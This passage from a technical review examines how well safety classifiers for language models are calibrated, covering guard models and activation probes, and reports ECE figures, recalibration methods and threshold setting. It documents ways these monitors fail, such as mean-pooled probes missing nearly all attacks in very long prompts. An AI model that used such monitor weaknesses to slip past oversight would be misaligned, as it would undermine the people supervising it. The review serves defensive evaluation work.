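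| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.287 | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.221 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| HarmBench-Llama | | | | | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.384 | 0.276 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | | | | | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.265 | 0.190 |
| MD-Judge | | | | | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 | 0.146 |

Most of these errors are too large for binning noise to explain. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins and compared confidence in the predicted class with accuracy. On WildGuardMix's 1,725 prompts, a calibrated guard with confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.02 from noise alone. The six guards' ECEs ranged from 0.080 to 0.286. On XSTest's 450 prompts, the noise could be as much as 0.04, so WildGuard's ECE of 0.050 is weak evidence of miscalibration. The study reports no intervals or formal calibration test.

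Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Their mistakes were mostly failures to flag harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed 35% of the harmful prompts and flagged 4% of the harmless ones.

Underconfidence also contributes to the miscalibration. SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 prompts, all harmful, and Llama Guard missed 13 of them and had an ECE of 0.326. Overconfidence can contribute at most the error rate, here 0.13, to this kind of ECE. At least 0.196 must therefore come from correct verdicts with too little confidence, and a higher temperature would lower their confidence further.

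Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. Llama Guard's ECE was 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on responses from Solar. That difference is too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences could be. Each of the ten sets contained only 33 to 69 responses. With so few, noise alone can produce an ECE of 0.11 to 0.16 if confidences are evenly spread, or about 0.02 if nearly all are around 0.97. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on responses from a single model perform less well on responses from other models. Differences in how often each model gave a harmful response could also contribute.

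The prompt can also distort a guard model's score for the response. When Liu and colleagues replaced every response with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless prompts but only 16% after harmful ones. A refusal of a harmful request could likewise get too high a harmfulness score. Operators should therefore test the calibration of response scores separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

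### What the repairs achieved

Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and used it on all the other benchmarks. The prompt averages in the table include XSTest, so they overstate the benefit of temperature scaling. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094 on XSTest, which accounts for most of the improvement in its average. On the four other prompt benchmarks that contain both harmful and harmless messages, temperature scaling changed each guard's average ECE by at most 0.015 and increased it for two of the six guards.

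The response averages are a fairer test because none of those labels were used to set the temperature. In those averages, the ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, by at most 0.033.

Labels from the right population helped more. For three versions of Llama Guard, the researchers fitted new temperatures on 100 cases from WildGuardMix's training data:

| Guard | Prompts: original | XSTest temperature | In-domain temperature | Responses: original | XSTest temperature | In-domain temperature |
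|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.286 | 0.260 | 0.199 | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.268 | 0.260 | 0.199 | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.164 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.086 |

Even the best of these values is well above what noise alone would produce. One reason may be that the guards produce far more false negatives than false positives, a bias in the overall level of their scores that temperature scaling cannot correct.

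Contextual calibration lowered the average prompt ECE for five of the six guards, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts when no labels are available. However, the averages include two benchmarks with only harmful prompts, where any upward shift in the scores looks like an improvement. WildGuard's ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.001 on one of these, but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation data, where fewer than a third of the prompts are harmful. Over the five benchmarks with both harmful and harmless prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE for only two of the six guards. This is weak evidence for using it on live traffic, where nearly all messages are harmless.

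Batch calibration raised the average prompt ECE for all six guards. On the harmful-only benchmarks, it pulled the average score down towards 0.5, although every score should have been near 1. Liu and colleagues also suspect a label imbalance.

### General language models and guards on the same items

Hu's Safety-Flag study, from the Illinois Institute of Technology, tested six general language models and four guard models on the same seven balanced benchmarks. The general models chose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag), and their confidence was the probability of the chosen letter. For each model, Hu fitted a temperature on a random half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, then averaged the results over 20 such splits. The last two columns of the table give the model's error rate on all items and its error rate on the half that remains when human reviewers take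 the items on which it is least confident.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | T | ECE before | ECE after | Errors, no review | Errors, half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
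| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Every model was overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. With about 1,400 items per model, this gap is far larger than chance would explain. Hu gives bootstrap intervals for ECE but no formal test. Because ECE is biased upward, it is more useful to compare it with the noise level of about 0.02 than with zero.

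After temperature scaling, five of the six models have an ECE close to 0.03, which is about what noise alone could produce with roughly 700 items in each test half. Llama-3.1-8B stays far above that because it flags almost everything, and only about 52% of the items it flagged were harmful. Temperature scaling can lower the scores of those flagged items towards 0.5 but never below it, whereas adding an intercept could move them below 0.5.

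Hu concludes that a deployment can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on a validation set. This is true only if the validation set resembles the traffic, and Hu's balanced items do not resemble most traffic. Correcting for the difference in prevalence requires changing the intercept, which scaling by a temperature cannot do.

Even a well-calibrated model's confidence could be poor at identifying its mistakes. OLMo-2-7B had one of the two lowest ECEs before scaling, but sending the least confident half of its items to reviewers lowered the error rate on the rest only from 32% to 25%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 14% to 4%. Temperature scaling doesn't change these results, because it keeps the items in the same order of confidence. The confidence that models stated in words had a lower ECE than token probabilities for all six models, but it was worse at ranking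 errors. Token probabilities are therefore the better choice for an operator who uses confidence only to choose items for review.

A model's calibration also depends on the exact prompt. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of immoral actions that OLMo-2-7B missed in one benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. A model with an edited prompt is effectively a new classifier and needs to be tested again.

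The guards did better on average, as the following results for six of the benchmarks show. (Hu left out the benchmark of immoral actions because content guards are not meant to detect them.)

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
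| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

Two of the guards, WildGuard and Aegis, had an advantage because their training data overlap with the benchmarks named after them. Without the overlapping results, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, still well below that of the general models.

### Newer guards and their developers' figures

Several developers now report the calibration of their own guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which estimates the log-probability of the text if it were unsafe and if it were safe. It uses the difference between the two as the logit of its score, instead of predicting a verdict token. This treats harmful and harmless messages as equally common, so the scores need a prevalence correction before use on most services.

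LLaDA-Guard's average ECE across seven benchmarks was 0.088, the lowest of 13 models. Llama Guard 3 came next with 0.095, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had 0.138. Lek and colleagues call their model's advantage stable across benchmarks, but it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven. Without uncertainty intervals, its narrow lead over Llama Guard 3 is weak evidence of better calibration. Its lead in log loss is clearer, 0.33 against 0.47.

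In the same comparison, Llama Guard 4 had an unremarkable ECE of 0.127 but an average log loss of 1.69, far worse than the 0.69 that would result from giving every message a score of 0.5. It must therefore have made some mistakes with extreme confidence. ECE can hide such mistakes because they add little to it, but they raise log loss a great deal. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrating language models that judge other models' answers, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE only as a secondary one.

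*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guards to give paraphrases of a text similar scores, which does not guarantee that the scores are accurate. The training lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE on the BeaverTails benchmark from 0.256 to 0.183. The paper describes the calibration of another guard, Granite Guardian, as maintained, but its own figures show that ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.089 for the smaller version and from 0.087 to 0.127 for the larger one.

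Two other developers build calibration into training. *UniGuard* (2026) presents the same case to the model in several formats and trains its confidence towards the average probability the model gives the correct label across them. It penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, on the grounds that a human can review a doubtful case. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses the opening words of a response to predict the risk that the response will be unsafe. Its published ECE compares these predictions with estimated risks instead of observed labels, so a low value shows only that the predictions agree with the estimates, which may be wrong.

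Published values for the same guard on the same benchmark can differ widely. The table shows ECE on BeaverTails in three studies.

| Guard | Liu and colleagues | *Guarding the Meaning* | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.323 | 0.256 | 0.266 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.232 | | 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | | 0.047 | 0.176 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | | 0.483 | 0.211 |

With 2,000 cases, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, noise could account for about 0.02. Differences in prompts, samples and model versions are more likely causes. For instance, ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time, so each study has to decide how to combine its answers into a single score. Liu and colleagues left it out for that reason. A published ECE therefore can't replace testing the guard on the actual service.

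## Calibration of activation probes

An activation probe uses numbers that a language model has already computed while processing a text, so it takes far less compute to run than a guard model. Its score usually comes from logistic regression or a similar model, so it looks like a probability. But routine choices in training and deployment can make the score poorly calibrated even when it ranks texts well.

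### Training a linear probe

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the *activations*, for every token. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the list has 8,192 numbers. To train a linear probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model, keeps the activations from one layer, and reduces each text to a single list a_i, for instance by averaging over its tokens. The developer then fits a logistic regression with one row and one label per text. With θ for the weights and b for the intercept, the score is

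s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵀa_i + b))).

Developers usually add a penalty on large weights. The common L2 version minimises

½ Σ θ_k² + C × (sum of the log losses of the training texts),

where a small C means a strong penalty. The language model itself does not change.

### Separable texts and the penalty

A probe often has more weights than training texts, so its training set is usually separable, and without a penalty the training scores would approach 0 and 1. A penalty keeps the scores less extreme, but how extreme they are depends heavily on the penalty setting C and much less on the probe's accuracy on new texts.

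An example with one weight shows how much C matters. Suppose 50 positive training texts have the value +1 on some feature and 50 negative ones have −1. The best weight w solves w = 100C/(1 + e^w). Suppose the feature's sign matches the label for only 90% of new texts, so the correct score for a new text with the value +1 is 0.90.

| C | Weight | Score at +1 | Calibration slope on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
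| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7.23 | 0.999 | 0.30 |

All three probes rank texts identically. The scores are not nearly extreme enough with the strong penalty and too extreme with the other two. Multiplying all activations by 10 has the same effect as multiplying C by 100, so the same value of C can give a strong penalty at one layer and a weak one at another with larger activations.

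In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) measured the calibration of probes that predict whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct. They trained the probes with C = 1 on 800 texts, fewer than the number of activations per token in any of their four language models. The ECE averaged 0.341 over the four models and four writing styles. If nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, an ECE that large would mean the probes misclassified about a third of the texts.

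Platt scaling lowered the average ECE to 0.135, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.234. Each test used only about 100 texts in ten bins, where noise alone can produce an ECE of about 0.10, so the probes may be close to well calibrated after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression probably did worse because about 100 labels are too few for such a flexible curve.

### Class balancing and the intercept

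Training sets for probes usually contain a far larger share of positives than live traffic does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its table of training data lists 1,969 attacks among 3,175 texts, or 62%. If a probe's scores were calibrated for that mix, the prevalence correction would turn a score of 0.99 into a probability of only about 6% on a service where one message in 1,000 is an attack.

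Class weights have the same effect even when the training set contains few positives. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained spam probes on 1,750 negative examples and as few as one positive. They gave the two classes equal total weight when training their linear probes. With ten positives, each counts as much as 175 negatives, which raises the logits by roughly log 175, or 5.2. A text with a 0.6% chance of being spam in the training mix would then score about 0.5. The weighting may help the probe rank texts, but an operator who reads its scores as probabilities will greatly overestimate the amount of spam.

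### From tokens to one score per text

A probe can also score each token separately and then combine the results. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six designs:

- **Mean:** the average of the token logits.
- **Max:** the highest token logit.
- **Last token:** the logit of the final token only.
- **Max of rolling means:** the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens.
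- **Softmax:** a weighted average in which tokens with higher logits count for more.
- **Attention:** a weighted average in which the probe learns the weights separately from the token scores.

The choice affects how the score changes with text length. The table shows the typical score of a harmless text, assuming its token logits vary independently around −4 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Tokens | Score from the mean | Score from the maximum |
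|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The maximum rises because a longer text has more chances to contain a token with an unusually high logit. The rise would be slower in real text, where neighbouring tokens have related logits. The mean avoids this problem but dilutes short harmful passages. With the mean, 100 harmful tokens with logits of +6 score 0.998 on their own, but adding 900 harmless tokens with logits of −4 lowers the score to 0.05.

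Developers sometimes train a probe with one rule and deploy it with another. For example, Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that learns its weights from averages over whole texts but, when deployed, uses the highest moving average along the text. The training does not tie the size of that maximum to a probability.

### One threshold on changed inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind evaluated their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash by error rates at a threshold and reported no calibration curve or ECE. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks.

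With those two weights, the ideal rule flags a prompt when its score is at least ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts. On traffic with one attack per 1,000 messages, a prompt exactly at that threshold would have about a 1% chance of being an attack. The researchers could find the threshold without knowing this probability, because error rates depend only on which prompts the probe flags.

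They then kept the threshold fixed and tested on prompts that differed from the training and validation data. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
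| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention, highest window average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The two linear probes perform almost equally on short prompts, but on long ones the probe that uses the mean misses nearly every attack, and the probe that uses the highest moving average flags one in seven harmless prompts. A test on short prompts would have revealed neither fault. A recalibration function fitted to short prompts would also be wrong for long ones, because the same score corresponds to a different probability of an attack.

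The researchers selected the design in the fourth row for further experiments. It takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Some of the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. For example, the attention probe's 0% comes from 812 long prompts, so its true rate could be as high as 0.4%.

The threshold also depends on how much weight the operator gives each type of error. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1 and later raised it to 5. With the higher weight, the selected design missed 8.6% of short attacks instead of 16.7%, but it falsely flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.2%.

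### Calibration curves for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues drew calibration curves for probes that detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a language model's output, such as medical or investment advice, could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o. To test the probes, they took texts from six existing data sets and had GPT-4o rate each text's stakes from 1 to 10. They discarded texts that GPT-4o rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence, then balanced each set so that half of its texts were high-stakes.

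The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on these sets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts. For the three best designs (attention, softmax and mean), the calibration curves lay mostly above the diagonal, so the probes underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels.

MTS Dialog, one of the two sets with the worst calibration, contains conversations between doctors and patients and has only 86 test texts. Ten equal bins would hold about nine texts each, and the observed rate in each bin would have a standard error of up to 17 percentage points, so the curve is weak evidence for or against good calibration. McKenzie and colleagues also attribute the result to the small sample.

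The result on the Mental Health set is less likely to be noise, because the set contains 540 social media posts. The probes also ranked these posts less well than nearly all the language-model classifiers in the study did, and the researchers suggest that the probes never properly learned what high stakes mean in such posts. The probes gave many false alarms on short fragments such as "What's the schedule?". Raising every score to correct the general underestimate would make those errors worse, so a single recalibration function cannot correct the scores on all six sets.

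The study compared the probes with language models prompted to classify the text and with others fine-tuned on the same synthetic texts. Most of these were relatively poorly calibrated too. The best of them, Llama-3.3-70B with a prompt, had an AUROC of 0.929 (another table in the paper gives 0.970), slightly higher than the probe's.

The way the test sets were built limits what an operator can learn from the curves. If 60% of the texts that score 0.40 in a balanced set are high-stakes, the score is too low for that set. But if only 10% of real conversations are high-stakes, correcting for prevalence lowers the 60% to 14%, and the same score is far too high. Discarding ambiguous texts also tends to make the observed frequencies more extreme than they would be in real traffic. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, so the curves cannot reveal errors that the probes learned from it.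 In a check of 20 texts per set, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues allowed for the miscalibration when they combined a probe with a larger model. They sent the larger model the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median, rather than to 0.5. The median is a reasonable guess at the boundary when half of the texts are high-stakes. If 1% are, the median text is harmless, and the doubtful cases lie near the 99th percentile. The researchers do not recommend this routing rule for real deployments. They averaged the two models' scores for the texts they sent on, which makes sense only if both scores are on a similar scale.

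### What "reliable" means with few positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test calibration, although their paper's title could suggest that their scores are reliable as probabilities. On balanced test sets, they measured AUROC and the share of positives detected at a 1% false-positive rate. Both measures depend only on how the probe ranks the texts.

Their main finding is that probes trained on one to ten positive examples rank cases better when they are also trained on many negatives instead of an equal number. The extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam emails and by 0.055 for dishonest answers. On spam text messages, which the probes had not seen in training, AUROC rose by only 0.012 and detection at the 1% rate fell by 3 percentage points. The test sets also left out cases in which the underlying language model did not know the right answer,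 which probably made the task easier than live monitoring.

A developer with only a few positive examples cannot check a probe's calibration. If the probe detects eight of ten held-out positives, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 49% to 94%. Harmless texts are plentiful, so the developer can still measure the false-positive rate precisely.

### A calibration check for probes

The methods for frozen classifiers apply to a probe once its developer has fixed everything that affects the score. A check has six steps:

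1. **Freeze the whole scoring procedure.** This includes the language model's version, the layer, the prompt format, the probe's weights, the rule for combining tokens and the maximum text length. Changing the mean to a maximum creates a new classifier.
2. **Score whole texts from new sources.** Excerpts hide the effect of length, and texts from the training sources hide the effect of new topics and styles. The sample should include several independent sources, in the proportions the service expects or with suitable weights.
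3. **Estimate the calibration intercept and slope.** Do this for all texts together and then for short and long texts and for each large source. A slope below 1 fits a penalty that was too weak, and a slope well above 1 fits one that was too strong. Scores that are too high throughout suggest balanced training. If the estimates change with length, the rule for combining tokens is the likely cause.
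4. **Recalibrate on separate labels.** Platt scaling is the natural first choice, because it corrects both the intercept and the slope. With a = −4 and b = 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.15. If the error changes with length, the operator can add a term for the logarithm of the number of tokens to the regression.
5. **Test the recalibrated scores on a third set of labels.** The sources in this set should also be new, because a function fitted to one source may not suit another.
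6. **Repeat the check when the language model changes.** A new version, or even further fine-tuning of the old one, can change what each activation represents. The old weights then produce scores with no known meaning, and the developer may need to retrain the probe before recalibrating it.

Recalibration cannot restore a probe's lost ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. When Mishra and colleagues applied their probes to a different medical exam, the average AUROC fell by 0.12 on one collection of questions and by 0.21 on another. Platt scaling could make those scores better calibrated, but recovering the lost AUROC would require a better probe.

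### When a threshold is enough

An operator who uses a probe only to flag texts for a second look does not need calibrated scores. The operator can take a random sample of 100,000 recent messages and set the threshold so that the probe flags the 100 with the highest scores. The probe will then flag about 0.1% of similar traffic, give or take 0.02 percentage points, and the share of all messages that it flags wrongly cannot be higher than that. The operator needs no labels to set this threshold, but still needs them to find out how many harmful messages the probe misses.

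Recalibration would not improve such a filter, because a threshold converted by Platt scaling with a positive slope flags the same texts. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about the confidence that language models state in words, where the fitted slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task. The two-stage system of Kramár and colleagues also needs only thresholds: it uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the 8% of prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

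The operator needs to know the prevalence to predict what fraction of flags will be correct. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected 43% of high-stakes texts at a 1% false-positive rate. At these rates, if 1% of conversations are high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's flags would be correct.

A measured false-positive rate also holds only for traffic similar to the sample it was measured on. For one of the language models that Mishra and colleagues studied, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on writing style. If users start writing differently or sending much longer texts, the operator should measure the rate again, even if nobody reads the scores as probabilities.
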